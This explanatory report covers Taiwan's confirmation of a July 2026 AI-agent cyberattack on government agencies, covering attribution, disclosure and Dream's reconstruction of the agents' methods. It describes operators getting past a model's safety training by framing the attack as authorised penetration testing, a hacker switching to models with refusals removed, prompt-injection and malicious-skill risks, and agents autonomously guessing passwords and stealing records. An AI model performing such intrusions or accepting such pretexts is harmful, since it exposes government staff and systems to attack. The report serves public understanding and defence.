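# Taiwan's confirmation of the July 2026 AI-assisted cyberattack, and why it named no country

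## The institutions, the tools and what it means to attribute a cyberattack

On 13 August 2026 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) confirmed that hackers had attacked government agencies in July with the help of AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a series of actions. The Financial Times had reported the attack a day earlier, based on research by the Israeli company Dream. The ministry said the attack came from overseas but did not disclose where, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). Dream's researchers thought the operators were probably connected to China, and much of the press agreed.

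### Taiwan's cybersecurity bodies

MODA's *數位發展部業務概況報告* (2025), a report to the legislature, lists the ministry's fields as telecommunications, information, cybersecurity, the internet and broadcasting. The ministry's Administration for Cyber Security, the agency that looks after the security of government networks, issued the statement of 13 August.

When the legislature amended the Cyber Security Management Act in August 2025, the Administration undertook to revise eight sets of rules under the Act within six months of its promulgation, according to its monthly bulletin, MODA's *資通安全網路月報* (2025). The Administration also collects threat intelligence from across the government. MODA's *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (March 2026)* (2026) records 73,093 items in one month. About half of the items the Administration could classify concerned scanning, probing and other ways of gathering information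 about a target. The report also counts 55 cybersecurity incidents for the month, about two thirds of them illegal intrusions.

The National Institute of Cyber Security is the technical body under the ministry. It sends alerts to agencies, and began sending them about the July attack on 20 July. The National Information Sharing and Analysis Center's *因應前沿AI資安威脅及資安事件,請各機關採取應對措施* (2026) passed on a later alert at the end of August. That alert carries the Institute's serial number and gives the Administration's telephone number for questions, which suggests how the two bodies share the work. Agencies had one month to find systems that should not be reachable from the open internet, such as forgotten websites, test machines and backup systems, and to report the results to their own chief information security officers.

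The National Security Bureau, Taiwan's main intelligence agency, is separate from the ministry and does name China. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026), published by Reuters, reports that the Bureau put Chinese cyberattacks on the island's key infrastructure, including hospitals and banks, at an average of 2.63 million a day in 2025, 6% more than the year before. The Bureau also said that some of the attacks coincided with military drills. A total that large must consist almost entirely of automated attempts, very few of which succeed, and it doesn't show who carried out any particular attack.

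A dispute over sovereignty underlies these figures. China claims Taiwan, a democracy with its own government, as its territory and has vowed to annex it, by force if necessary, as CNN noted in its coverage of the July attack. Taiwanese officials regard cyberattacks as part of "hybrid warfare" that also includes disinformation and daily military drills near the island. An official accusation of hacking therefore becomes part of the larger dispute.

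China and Taiwan also accuse each other of cyberattacks. TechNadu's *China Blames Taiwan for Cyberattack on Major Tech Firm and Several Intrusions* reports that police in the Chinese city of Guangzhou publicly blamed Taiwanese-backed hackers for attacks on more than 1,000 important networks. Beijing has also been putting more resources into using disinformation to counter democracies' attribution statements, according to *China's Expanding Cyber Playbook*, a policy paper from the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation. If Taipei names China, it can expect a denial and quite possibly a counter-accusation, and it may have to decide how much of its evidence to show.

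### AI agents, OpenClaw and Hermes

A conventional chatbot answers a prompt and then waits for the next one. An AI agent works in a loop towards a goal the user sets. The language model chooses a step, such as opening a web page or running a command, and the program around it carries out that step and returns the result. The model then chooses the next step, and the loop continues until the model marks the task as finished or someone stops it. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency makes a similar distinction in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026). It says agents make plans, use tools such as web browsers and act on a user's behalf, while conventional AI tools respond to a single prompt.

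OpenClaw began as a personal assistant. ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, dates the software's launch to November 2025, when it was called ClawdBot. It runs on the user's own computer, connects to chat applications such as WhatsApp and Discord, reads and writes files, manages calendars and searches the web. Users the Administration interviewed for its March report described errands such as comparing prices and buying household goods.

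Hermes is a general-purpose agent from the AI company Nous Research. Like OpenClaw, it becomes an attack tool only when someone sets it up as one. The AI Incident Database's *Hermes Agent* page lists it in the attack on Taiwan and in an intrusion at Thailand's Ministry of Finance the same month, where an unidentified hacker left it running unattended.

Both programs are open source, so anyone may download, alter and run the code. Users choose the language model, and either pay a company for access to one or run one on their own hardware. The agent programs' developers have no practical way to vet users or block malicious ones.

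The company that supplies the model does have some control, because it can train the model to refuse. *BOSSAI*, an investigation by the security company Acronis, describes how refusals affected a lone hacker who ran twelve agents. Commercial models helped with the hacker's infrastructure but resisted every request to find or exploit a vulnerability. The hacker then switched to models on local machines with the refusals removed, and these worked, though less well.

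This matters for identifying who attacked Taiwan. A custom-built attack platform used to suggest an organisation with money and staff. Anthropic observes in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) that public attack frameworks now give much of the same tooling to anyone who downloads them, and that the operators in the cases it has seen range from state services to lone individuals. An investigator who finds OpenClaw or Hermes on a server therefore learns very little about who put it there.

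Taiwanese officials knew about OpenClaw's risks months before the attack. In a press release of 25 March 2026, the Administration for Cyber Security's *小心AI代理變資安破口 資安署提醒導入OpenClaw應落實五項資安防護* (2026), they warned that such agents hold very high system privileges and run around the clock, so that a badly configured one can give hackers a way into a personal computer or a company network. They described three ways in which this could happen:

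- An attacker hides instructions in a web page or a social media comment. The agent reads them as if they were orders and deletes files or changes settings.
- An attacker publishes a malicious "skill", an add-on that gives the agent a new ability, and users install it.
- The agent runs for so long that it has to compress its earlier context to save space. Its safety rules can disappear in the process.

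The Administration recommended five safeguards. Users should install the agent on a separate or virtual machine, give it its own accounts with temporary permissions, and require human approval for risky operations. They should also inspect every skill before installing it and write the safety rules into the agent's long-term memory file, which it loads each time it runs.

All of this advice concerns people who use OpenClaw themselves, because the Administration was worried about hackers taking over somebody else's agent. In July the hackers brought their own, so following all five recommendations, or even banning OpenClaw outright, would not have made an agency any safer from them. The Administration had, however, warned separately about attackers using AI. Digital Watch's *Taiwan urges stronger defences amid AI-driven cyber threats* records that in May it said new models, including Anthropic's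 Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were making attacks cheaper and larger in scale, and urged agencies and companies to strengthen their basic defences.

### Dream and its interest in the case

Most of what the public knows about the hackers' methods comes from Dream, a company whose founders include Shalev Hulio, former chief executive of the spyware maker NSO Group, and Sebastian Kurz, a former chancellor of Austria. *Kurz' Cybersecurity-Firma ist nun drei Milliarden Dollar wert* (Steininger, 2026) reports that Dream was founded in 2023 and has its headquarters in Tel Aviv, offices in Vienna and Abu Dhabi, and customers in Europe, the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

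Dream sells to governments and to the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. It says it works directly with heads of state, ministries and national cyber authorities. Globes' *Dream Security raises $260m at $3b valuation* (2026) describes three products. Sphere detects and blocks attacks by state actors. Hero looks for weaknesses and routes that attackers from countries such as Russia, Iran and China might use. Atlas is a language model that a state can run in its own data centres, without relying on American suppliers.

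The company raised $260 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $3 billion, up from $1.1 billion in February 2025, according to Dina's *Dream raises $260m at $3bn, tripling its value in 16 months* (2026). The National's *AI firm Dream raises $260m at $3bn valuation* (2026) reported that it planned to expand in Asia, among other regions. Two months after raising the money, the company announced in its analysis that AI agents had broken into an Asian government. It sells protection against very similar attacks.

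The findings may still be true. Dream has a research group whose record outsiders can check. Its *Research & news* page lists advisories on flaws in Samba and ScadaBR, two open-source programs that any specialist can download and test. The July attack is harder to check because Dream holds the evidence. Dream declined to share the data with Reuters, and TechRadar's *World first autonomous end to end AI attack against Taiwan* criticises Dream's analysis for giving no technical indicators that other defenders could look for in their own systems.

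Dream's commercial interest is most relevant to its claims about how autonomous the agents were and how new the method was. Amir Becker, Dream's chief strategy officer and a veteran of the Israeli military's Unit 8200, said that he had never seen such autonomy directed at a government. Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* quotes his advice: "This must be the basic assumption of every government around the globe." Dream wants those governments as customers. The company was more restrained about the attackers' identity. It attributed the attack to no specific group, although a firm that sells defences against hostile states has a reason to find a state responsible.

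### Attribution as a ladder of claims

Attribution is a judgement about who carried out a cyberattack. The word covers several claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Typical evidence | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine:** the attack came through this computer | Network addresses, server logs | Attackers rent servers abroad or route traffic through other people's computers |
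| **Language:** the operator works in this language | Notes, instructions and comments in recovered files | Many countries can share a language, and an attacker can plant text |
| **Location:** the operator was in this country | Home internet connections, working hours | Attackers can disguise their connection, and neighbouring countries share time zones |
| **Group:** the same people carried out earlier attacks | Recurring malware, servers and habits | Hackers copy, sell and share tools |
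| **State:** a government directed the attack | Orders, payments, employment records | Outsiders rarely see such evidence, and hackers can act for their own profit |

The Guangzhou police illustrated the lowest level of attribution when they alleged that Taiwan's hackers had hidden behind network addresses in the United States, France, South Korea and Japan. Security companies do much of their attribution at the level of the group, and some have formal procedures for it. Unit 42, the research team of the American company Palo Alto Networks, developed a framework for linking malicious activity to specific groups using systematic evidence instead of subjective assessment.

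A case from November 2026 shows how far apart the rungs can be. Antoniuk (2026), in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments*, reported on an exposed server that the security company CloudSEK traced to a hacking group called Silent Lynx. The operator used Hermes, mostly with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and wrote to it in Russian. Test connections came from a home internet provider in Kazakhstan. CloudSEK concluded with medium confidence that the group had ties to Kazakhstan, though someone judging only by the models might have guessed China, or Russia if judging only by the language. CloudSEK did not establish a connection to the Kazakh government, although the victims, including the document system used by Tajikistan's ministries, were the sort that interest an intelligence service.

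The word "linked" in that headline, like "China-linked", can mean any level of attribution from location upwards. CNN's experts judged it highly probable that whoever was behind the July attack, "whether public or private", had a link to China, which leaves open whether the Chinese state was involved.

The choice of target is also a poor guide to who is behind an attack. The lone hacker in Acronis' investigation, who stole data from emergency services in Taiwan, was operating from Taiwan. *Chinese-Speaking Hackers Use Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek AI Agents* (Kathir, 2026) describes a campaign by Chinese-speaking operators whose targets included the historical archives of the Kuomintang, one of Taiwan's main political parties. Their most serious confirmed breach was at the government of Fengtai, a district of Beijing, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that Chinese speakers who attack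 Taiwan work for the Chinese state.

Investigators can also reach a conclusion and keep it to themselves. A private judgement only has to be good enough for the people who will act on it, for instance by blocking an address or briefing a minister. It can rest on secret sources and be quite uncertain. Public attribution is a government's open statement that a named group or state was responsible. It invites demands for proof, may reveal how the government got its information, and commits the government to a position towards the accused. A company that publishes a name risks its reputation but does not commit any state to a position.

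A government that names nobody may therefore know a great deal or very little. The Administration said its investigation had determined the source of the July attacks, but the ministry did not disclose it. "Source" could mean a state or a few rented servers abroad.

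## How the attack became public

The public first heard of the attack six weeks after it began. Dream and the Taiwanese government knew earlier, but neither has published a full chronology. Neither has disclosed the day the ministry's staff noticed the attack or the day Dream passed on its warning.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who supplied the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 July | AI agents map government systems and break into accounts | Dream |
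| July, day not given | The ministry's monitoring units detect the attack | The ministry |
| From 20 July | The National Institute of Cyber Security sends alerts to agencies | The ministry |
| Not public | Dream warns a country in the Asia-Pacific region | Nobody |
| 12 August | The Financial Times reports the attack and the ministry's refusal to comment; Dream publishes its analysis | Press reports |
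| 13 August | The ministry confirms the attack | The ministry |
| By 19 August | The Administration for Cyber Security's bulletin for July adds some technical details | Date of an archived copy |

### From the first activity to the first alert

*The Agentic AI threat cluster*, a blog post by the American security company Tenable, gives the exact dates of the four days that Dream described. Those days cover the activity Dream could reconstruct from the files it recovered. The attack probably lasted longer, because somebody must have set up the agents beforehand and the operators may have gone on using what they stole.

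The government's dates come from the ministry's press release of 13 August. 謝 (2026) reported in *境外駭客發動AI Agent攻擊政府機關 數發部啟動應變聯防*, for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, that monitoring units found the abnormal attack in July, the Institute issued a series of alerts from 20 July, and the government began investigating immediately.

The alerts were a response to the detection, so the detection came no later than 20 July and possibly much earlier. If the monitoring units noticed the agents in the first days of July, they caught an attack in progress, but other agencies then waited about two weeks for an alert. If the units noticed them around 20 July, the agents had finished the work Dream describes two weeks before anyone in the government saw it. The units may instead have detected a later phase of the same campaign. The ministry has not published enough to show which of these happened.

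Officials were discussing attacks of this kind at the time, whether or not they knew that one had taken place. On 9 July, five days after the last activity in Dream's account, the government's cybersecurity taskforce held a committee meeting that covered the response to threats from frontier AI models. The public minutes of a later management meeting at the ministry, 數位發展部's *第27次主管會議紀錄* (2026), record this discussion. They also record that a deputy minister attended a meeting of Asia-Pacific digital and AI ministers in Chengdu, China, from 23 to 25 July. The first alerts had gone out three days before that meeting began. Nothing published connects the trip with the ministry's silence about the attack.

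On 31 July the Administration published a guide to help companies respond to cyber incidents. It covers six common situations (infected devices, stolen accounts, phishing, payment fraud, ransomware and floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline) but not attacks by AI agents.

Some later reports give 20 July as the day the attack began. Codekeeper's *Taiwan Hit by AI-Assisted Cyber-Attack Targeting Government Agencies* attributes that date to the ministry, and AInauten's *Taiwan says it was hit by ‘abnormal’ AI-assisted cyber-attack* repeats it in a summary of a press story. In the ministry's press release, the date applies only to the alerts. The mistake probably came from shortening a sentence like one in Blanchard and Satter's Reuters report, which says the attack was detected in July and then mentions the alerts "beginning July 20".

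The wrong date makes Dream and the ministry seem to contradict each other or to describe two different attacks. It also hides the delay of at least sixteen days between the last activity Dream described and the first alert.

### How Taiwan's name came out

Dream briefed the Financial Times before any other outlet. On 12 August the newspaper published its story, and Dream published its own analysis of an attack on an Asian government it did not name.

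Taiwan's Central News Agency summarised the newspaper's report in Chinese the next morning, in *金融時報：疑與中國有關駭客利用自主AI工具 入侵台灣政府網站* (2026). According to this summary, Dream refused to confirm which government the hackers had attacked, citing company policy, but said it had informed an "Asia-Pacific" country of the intrusion. One person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the target was Taiwan.

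That person remains anonymous and could have worked for Dream, the Taiwanese government or somebody else. A single anonymous source is weak evidence, but a careful reader could have identified Taiwan from Dream's description alone. According to Dream, the stolen material was in traditional Chinese characters, which only three governments normally use on their websites: those of Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. The targets also included a nuclear safety regulator, and neither Hong Kong nor Macau has a nuclear power station.

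The ministry's statement of 13 August matched Dream's earlier account on the month of the attack, the type of target and the use of OpenClaw, leaving little reason to doubt that Taiwan was the victim.

Blanchard and Satter write for Reuters that Dream declined to name the government. Their previous sentence can give the impression that it did, because it says Dream described the theft of personnel records from "Taiwan's justice ministry". Reuters most likely took Dream's description of the agencies and added the country from the Financial Times.

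Accounts differ on who discovered the attack. The Central News Agency's summary and TechRadar credit Dream's researchers with finding it first, while the ministry credits its own monitoring units. The date of Dream's warning could settle the matter, but neither side has made it public. If Dream gave the warning before 20 July, it may have prompted the Institute's alerts, and the ministry's account omits an important part of the story. If the warning came later, Taiwan had found the attack without help. Both could also have found it independently, Taiwan from traffic on its own networks and Dream from files the attackers left behind.

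Dream has not confirmed that the country it informed was Taiwan, though it would have had little reason to warn another country. The office that received the warning is also not publicly known. If the warning went to an intelligence agency or a single affected ministry, it might have taken days to reach the people who send out alerts.

### The refusal and the confirmation

The Financial Times asked the ministry about the attack before publishing. A spokesperson declined to comment, citing confidentiality, but said the government followed established reporting and response procedures for every incident involving its agencies or critical infrastructure.

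The spokesperson did not issue a denial in the answer, but did talk about AI agents in general. The spokesperson said the agents had created a double problem for defenders, because attacks were becoming automated and the agents were themselves a new weak point. The second point repeated the Administration's March warning about hijacked agents.

By the morning of 13 August the ministry had gone from declining to comment to confirming the attack. Newtalk published the Central News Agency's summary, which included the refusal to comment, at 5:57 a.m. Taipei time. Reuters' *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026), which included the confirmation, appeared on the Israeli site Ynet at 10:18 a.m. Taipei time. The refusal must be older than the Newtalk report, since the ministry gave it before the Financial Times went to press. Wang and LaMattina's *China-Linked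 Hackers Use AI Tools To Target Taiwan*, published by the broadcaster TaiwanPlus, includes both answers on the same page. One script reports that the ministry declined to comment, and another reports that it had detected the attacks in July and finished investigating their origin.

The ministry gave no reason for the change, so any explanation for it is inference. The order of events is public, and Focus Taiwan presents the statement as following the Financial Times report.

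The simplest explanation for the confirmation is that a major newspaper had already named Taiwan, so continuing to refuse would have kept very little secret and left Dream's version as the only one available. That version was embarrassing because it described at least 85 compromised accounts and more than 2,500 stolen personnel records. By confirming the attack, the ministry could add that its own staff had detected it and that the affected agencies had dealt with it.

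The investigation may also have only just ended. The ministry said on 13 August that it had finished investigating the attack's source, methods and extent, and an official may well refuse to discuss an open case. But the ministry did not say when it finished, and finishing on the night after the Financial Times report would be quite a coincidence. A more ordinary explanation is that the spokesperson lacked permission to discuss the case until more senior officials gave it the next morning. Nobody has published evidence for any of these explanations.

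### What the "established procedures" require

The procedures the spokesperson mentioned come from the Cyber Security Management Act and the incident rules under it, both of which had been revised shortly before the July attack. *The President announced the amendments to the Cyber Security Management Act*, by Tseng, Chen and Kai, reports that the Act had not been amended since it took effect in January 2019. The legislature passed the amendments on 29 August 2025, and the president promulgated them on 24 September. The Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, brought the amended Act into force on 1 December, and the ministry reissued the incident rules on 5 January 2026.

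The Act makes MODA the responsible authority and lets it assign the practical work to a specialised agency. Two kinds of organisation have duties under it:

- **Government agencies**, central and local, along with public corporations that exercise official powers. Military and intelligence agencies are exempt.
- **"Specific non-government agencies"**, which include providers of critical infrastructure, state-owned enterprises, certain foundations and other bodies under government control.

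The justice ministry and the nuclear safety agency belong to the first group. Dream also described attacks on at least seven energy companies. Any that are state-owned or that the government has designated as critical infrastructure providers belong to the second group. Ordinary private companies have no duty to report under this Act.

The Act defines an incident as a condition that indicates a possible security breach or a failure of protective measures and that affects how a system works. A break-in that exposes data would normally qualify, but a scan that finds nothing useful might not, so an agency that the hackers only probed may have had nothing to report.

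Under the incident rules in force until January 2026, an agency had to report an incident within one hour of learning of it. It then had 72 hours to contain the damage or restore its systems after a less serious incident, and 36 hours after a more serious one. Tseng and colleagues explain that the 2025 amendments responded to worsening threats, so the current rules are unlikely to give agencies longer. Because the reporting deadline runs from when the agency learns of the incident, an agency that learned of the July attack only from the Institute's alert would have met the deadline by reporting on 20 July, more than two weeks after the break-in.

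The current rules, as MODA reissued them, keep the four grades of the older version. Each grade has separate tests for leaks, for tampering and for interrupted services. The tests for leaks work roughly as follows:

| Grade | Leaks that qualify |
|---|---|
| 1 | A minor leak of information outside the agency's core work |
| 2 | A serious leak of such information, or a minor leak of core information unrelated to running critical infrastructure |
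| 3 | A serious leak of that core information, or a minor leak of official secrets or of core information about running critical infrastructure |
| 4 | The gravest cases, such as a leak of state secrets |

The ministry has not published a grade for the July attack, and outsiders can't reliably work one out. The grade for the theft of 2,500 personnel records depends on whether the justice ministry counts staff records as core information and how it judges the size of the leak. Separate agencies may also have reported their own parts of the campaign at different grades.

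Under the handling procedure that MODA wrote for agencies before the 2026 revision, the head of the IT unit leads the response to a grade 1 or 2 incident, and the agency's chief information security officer leads it at grade 3 or 4. For these more serious incidents, the agency must also alert its superior body by telephone or a similar route, and hold a meeting once it has contained the initial damage. The Administration reports them to the Executive Yuan's Office of Homeland Security. If any part of the July attack reached grade 3, officials outside the ministry should have known about it long before the Financial Times did.

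Under the same procedure, as MODA describes it, an agency decides whether to announce an incident after considering how quickly it can restore its services and how the incident affects the people concerned. The 2025 amendments added Article 17(5), a provision on help and public announcements in major incidents, which MODA listed among the main changes in a briefing that November. An older provision on the same subject, for non-government bodies, allowed but did not require the authorities to publish the necessary details at a suitable time. Taiwan's data protection law separately requires an agency to inform people whose personal data has leaked, but the agency can do so privately.

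The spokesperson's answer was therefore accurate but revealed very little. An agency could follow all the procedures on time without the public ever hearing of the attack. The ministry appears to have chosen to confirm the attack on 13 August, rather than being forced to by a legal deadline.

### Later disclosures

The most informative official addition came in a routine publication. In its bulletin for July, available by 19 August, MODA reported that hackers had used open-source agents, including OpenClaw and Hermes, against government websites. The press release of 13 August had named only OpenClaw. The hackers had broken into a cloud service and data had leaked from it. They had also exploited existing flaws in individual websites, of three kinds:

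- SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an ordinary input field.
- Path traversal, in which an attacker alters a file address to reach folders that should be off limits.
- Arbitrary file download, in which a website hands over any file an attacker asks for.

All three weaknesses are old and well known. The mention of Hermes supports Dream's account, but the Administration may have read Dream's analysis before it finished the bulletin, so the support may not be independent.

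The bulletin also lists 145 incident reports for July, of which 62 came from drills and 83 were real. The total was 38% lower than in July 2025, so the attack did not produce an unusual number of reports. The Administration did not say how many of the 83 were related to the attack.

Elsewhere in the bulletin, the Administration describes a government website with a serious flaw in its password reset. The site had put the emailed verification code in the web page's source code, where an attacker who knew a user's email address could read it without opening the user's mail. The Administration did not connect this case to the AI agents, and the two may be unrelated.

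Other official communications added little. On 14 August, 三立新聞網's *「前所未有」AI自主網攻！台灣85政府帳號、核安機關遭駭* reported the ministry's confirmation that it had known of the attack in July. The public minutes of the ministry's 18 August managers' meeting list the cybersecurity work of the Administration and the Institute but don't mention the attack. They omit the minister's remarks and the items for discussion, so the managers may have discussed it. The alert at the end of August about forgotten and exposed systems fits the ministry's finding that the attackers had used backup and test systems to reach other systems.

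In November the ministry spoke publicly about another series of AI-assisted thefts. The Taiwanese edition of The Epoch Times, in *AI助駭客偷百萬個資 數發部：慎防精準詐騙* (2026), reported that hackers had taken more than a million personal records from over ten companies and online platforms. Nothing published links these thefts to the July attack.

As of early December 2026, the justice ministry, the nuclear safety agency and the legislature appear to have given no public account of the July attack. Identification of the individual agencies still depends on Dream's files and reporting based on them.

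## What Dream found in the attackers' files

Nearly every published number about the July attack comes from Dream's post *Inside a Multi-Agent AI Framework Used to Compromise Government Entities in Asia*, which the AI Incident Database lists among its reports on the case in *Incident 1646*. Dream's researchers reconstructed the attack from files the hackers had left online, so they know much more about the hackers' side than about the government's.

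### The archive and how it surfaced

The archive held 1,395 files totaling 160 megabytes. According to the technology news site Tom's Hardware, it surfaced online during Dream's wider tracking of hackers, which suggests that the researchers weren't looking for an attack on Taiwan in particular. But according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), Dream was already investigating the campaign when it found the files. In that case, Dream may have had other evidence to compare with them, but if Tom's Hardware is right, it probably had only the archive to begin with.

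Press accounts of Dream's work don't explain where the hackers had stored the archive or why a stranger could open it. The most likely reason is carelessness, which has exposed other hackers who use the same software. Unit 42 saw the whole workspace of another Chinese-speaking hacker because his agent had started a file server in its own home directory. The hacker in the Kazakhstan case also left a server open. Agents need their notes, instructions and earlier results as they work, so these tend to be stored together, and one wrong setting can expose them all.

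The files included internal status reports, analyses of the targets, logs of the agents' work and data copied from government systems. The reports and the stolen data are in different forms of written Chinese, which is the main clue to who the operators were. Blanchard and Satter quote Dream as calling the collection the hackers' "complete operational workspace". Dream probably can't be sure it was complete, because the operators could have kept files on other machines.

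### What the attackers' own records can prove

Records like these are very good evidence of what the agents tried, in what order, and what they did after a failure. The victim's own logs would show much less of this. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck said, in comments TechRadar published, that the attack would look like a security scan in ordinary web and login records. A defender would have to follow one account from system to system to notice anything odd.

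The files are less reliable about what happened inside the government's systems. The best evidence they contain is copied data, because thousands of personnel records in a hacker's folder show that somebody obtained them. But the records could have come from an older leak, and only the government can rule that out, by comparing them with the real staff lists.

A log entry that records a success is weaker evidence, because an agent can misread a server's reply. The agents in this attack did so at least once, when they recorded a suspected database flaw that turned out to be a slow response from an email server.

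A log can also show that an agent reached files without showing that it took them. In the intrusion at Thailand's Ministry of Finance, an agent catalogued documents belonging to the permanent secretary's office. The security company Hunt.io examined the logs and found no evidence that the documents had left the network, according to Security Affairs' *Thailand’s Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*.

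The archive is very unlikely to be a forgery. A forger would have had to invent or obtain thousands of plausible records and write logs to match them. The ministry's confirmation also matched Dream's account on the main points, though it doesn't establish that every number is correct.

The archive may well be missing parts of the campaign. In its bulletin for July, the Administration for Cyber Security said the hackers had broken into a cloud service and exploited three kinds of website flaw, including SQL injection. Press accounts of Dream's analysis list other weaknesses, and the only SQL injection they mention is the false alarm with the email server. Neither the Administration nor Dream has explained the difference. The Administration may have been describing break-ins that left no trace in Dream's files, or the two may have classified some of the same flaws differently.

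### The course of the attack

According to Dream, the attack lasted four days, from 1 to 4 July, and came in 12 waves. In each wave the system gave every agent its own target or technique, and up to eight agents worked at the same time. *Farming The Mainframe* (Exploring ChatGPT, 2026), a newsletter article that cites Dream's post, adds that the agents were labelled A to Q. That makes 17 labels if the hackers used every letter, but 17 agents needn't have worked at the same time, since the system can start a new agent whenever there is a new task.

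**Mapping.** The agents started from one government web portal that used single sign-on, which lets users open many separate services with one login. These services have to exchange technical information about where users sign in, and some of that information was publicly accessible. The agents used it to map 21 connected systems. They also found public documentation for software developers and downloaded two sample projects, which they searched for flaws. Tenable reports that this search produced no confirmed way in. The agents successfully exploited flaws in the live systems instead.

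Some employees had passwords that followed a predictable pattern. The agents tried likely passwords and got into 85 accounts, 84 of which gave access to internal systems without any further check, such as a code sent to the user's phone. Press reports don't say how many accounts the agents tried, so the share of staff with weak passwords is unknown.

That is a success rate of 98.8%, and the system had estimated a 99% chance beforehand. The close match is only weak evidence that the estimate was sound, though SecureWorld treats it as proof. Nearly all of the 84 logins worked because the internal systems accepted the first login and required no further check. With a second check in place, nearly all of them would have failed together, so the match amounts to about one correct prediction.

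The agents copied at least 2,564 personnel records, which Blanchard and Satter report came from the justice ministry. One employee may have several records, so the number of people affected could be lower. The agents also took a full export of a user database, details of internal networks, and passwords and keys that government systems use to connect to databases and to each other. The press covered this data much less, although it may have been more useful to the hackers than the staff records, since a working key can open further systems until an administrator replaces it.

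When a route failed, the system sent an agent to look for another. These research sessions appear in the hackers' files as "Learning Cycles". According to Dream's description, quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, agents searched vulnerability databases, the code-sharing site GitHub and published security research for techniques that suited the government's software. What they found went into the next wave.

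The system also ranked its options with what Dream calls Bayesian scoring. Bayesian reasoning starts with an estimate of how likely something is and revises it as evidence comes in. The system scored each suspected weakness by the evidence for it. It scored each whole route into the network by how many steps the agents had already confirmed and how likely they were to meet an obstacle they couldn't get past. The agents then worked on the most promising routes first. The Financial Times, as quoted by Security Affairs, reported that Dream found this constant re-ranking the most striking feature of the attack.

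Agents also checked one another's results. During the campaign they threw out seven false positives, which were reported weaknesses that did not exist. According to the logs, a finding had to pass six separate rounds of independent verification before it counted as confirmed. These rounds may not have been fully independent. If the checking agents ran on the same language model as the agents they checked, they would tend to make the same mistakes. It is also much harder to establish how many errors the agents missed than how many they caught.

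Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* that none of the break-ins depended on a flaw unknown to security specialists. The agents found weaknesses that specialists have been telling organisations to fix for years. Besides the predictable passwords and the missing second check, these included test pages that developers had left on live systems, a user database that required no login, and a service that didn't check whether login tokens were genuine.

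Hogue-Spears thinks the real change is that the agents linked the steps of the attack, not that they worked fast. He points out that ordinary scanning programs have tested thousands of addresses at machine speed for two decades. The agents used a guessed password to open a new session, used that session to reach a service the account had never visited, and went back to a suspected weakness until they had settled whether it was real. A human intruder does the same things, but a small team could hardly have followed so many routes at once for four days.

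People still had to choose the target and build the system, however much the agents did by themselves afterwards. The operators got past the language model's safety training by presenting the whole operation as authorised penetration testing, in which an organisation hires specialists to break into its own systems and report the weaknesses.

Becker, Dream's chief strategy officer, stressed that anyone can obtain every component of the system. But Dream also wrote, in a post quoted by CyberScoop, that a system working at this level "takes more work than ‘just’ running a model" and needs careful adjustment. Both statements can be true, because the parts cost little or nothing but putting them together took skill.

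### Which organisations the hackers entered

After the first targets, the agents turned to the government's technology suppliers, a government email system, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Dream wrote, in a post quoted by CyberScoop, that the agents were "scanning them all in parallel" for weaknesses and badly configured systems. Scanning a system means sending it requests from outside and studying the replies. A scan may reveal a way in, but the hackers still have to use it.

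Some reports kept this distinction. Blanchard and Satter wrote that the agents scanned the nuclear safety agency for vulnerabilities, SecureWorld also used "scan", and Exploring ChatGPT described reconnaissance. Others used verbs that suggest a break-in. Lagonsin wrote that the operation "moved into" the nuclear agency and the energy companies, and Security Affairs and TechRadar both used "hit". Liu's CNN report, *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, said the attack "extended to" these targets, which could mean a scan or a break-in. The Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網 said in its headline that hackers had broken into the nuclear safety agency.

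Dream's sentence is the best evidence available, and it is evidence only of a scan. Dream also had a strong commercial reason to announce a break-in at a nuclear regulator if the files had shown one. The operators may have returned later to exploit a weakness the agents had found, and an archive covering four days wouldn't necessarily show it, but nobody has published evidence that they did. Even a break-in at the agency would not have given the hackers control of a reactor, because the agency supervises nuclear power stations and doesn't run them.

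| Target | What the agents did, on Dream's account |
|---|---|
| Employee accounts | Got into 85 |
| Internal systems behind the shared login | Entered with 84 of those accounts |
| Personnel records | Copied at least 2,564 |
| User database | Copied in full |
| A government web application | Entered, though lasting access is in doubt |
| Government technology suppliers | Scanned |
| Government email system | Scanned |
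| Nuclear safety agency | Scanned |
| Energy companies, at least seven | Scanned |

The agents mapped 21 systems, but an agent can map a system without logging in to it. SecureWorld, which follows Dream's analysis most closely, reports that the agents tested the stolen accounts on every internal system that trusted the shared login, but does not give the number of systems they entered.

The doubt about the web application comes from Dream's own post. Lagonsin and Exploring ChatGPT both report that the hackers established persistent access, a way to return later. Hogue-Spears noticed that Dream claims in the summary at the top of the post that backdoors were installed, but says further down that a login check blocked the web shell, a small program that hackers plant on a server to control it remotely. Dream may have been counting the developers' forgotten test pages as backdoors, since these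 let visitors in without a password. The hackers could also have returned with the stolen passwords until someone changed them. So they probably did have some way back in, but it's not clear that they installed one.

### Figures that went wrong in retelling

Dream reported at most eight agents at a time, with labels that stop at Q, so the figure of 81 agents in some accounts of the attack is far too high.

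Others report 85 hacked websites instead of 85 accounts. Dream counted employees' accounts, and many accounts can belong to one site. The mistake is easy to make because the Financial Times report opened with hackers who had compromised "government websites" and gave the number 85 further down. OODA Loop's *China-linked hackers hit Taiwan in unprecedented ‘autonomous’ AI cyber attack* excerpts that opening.

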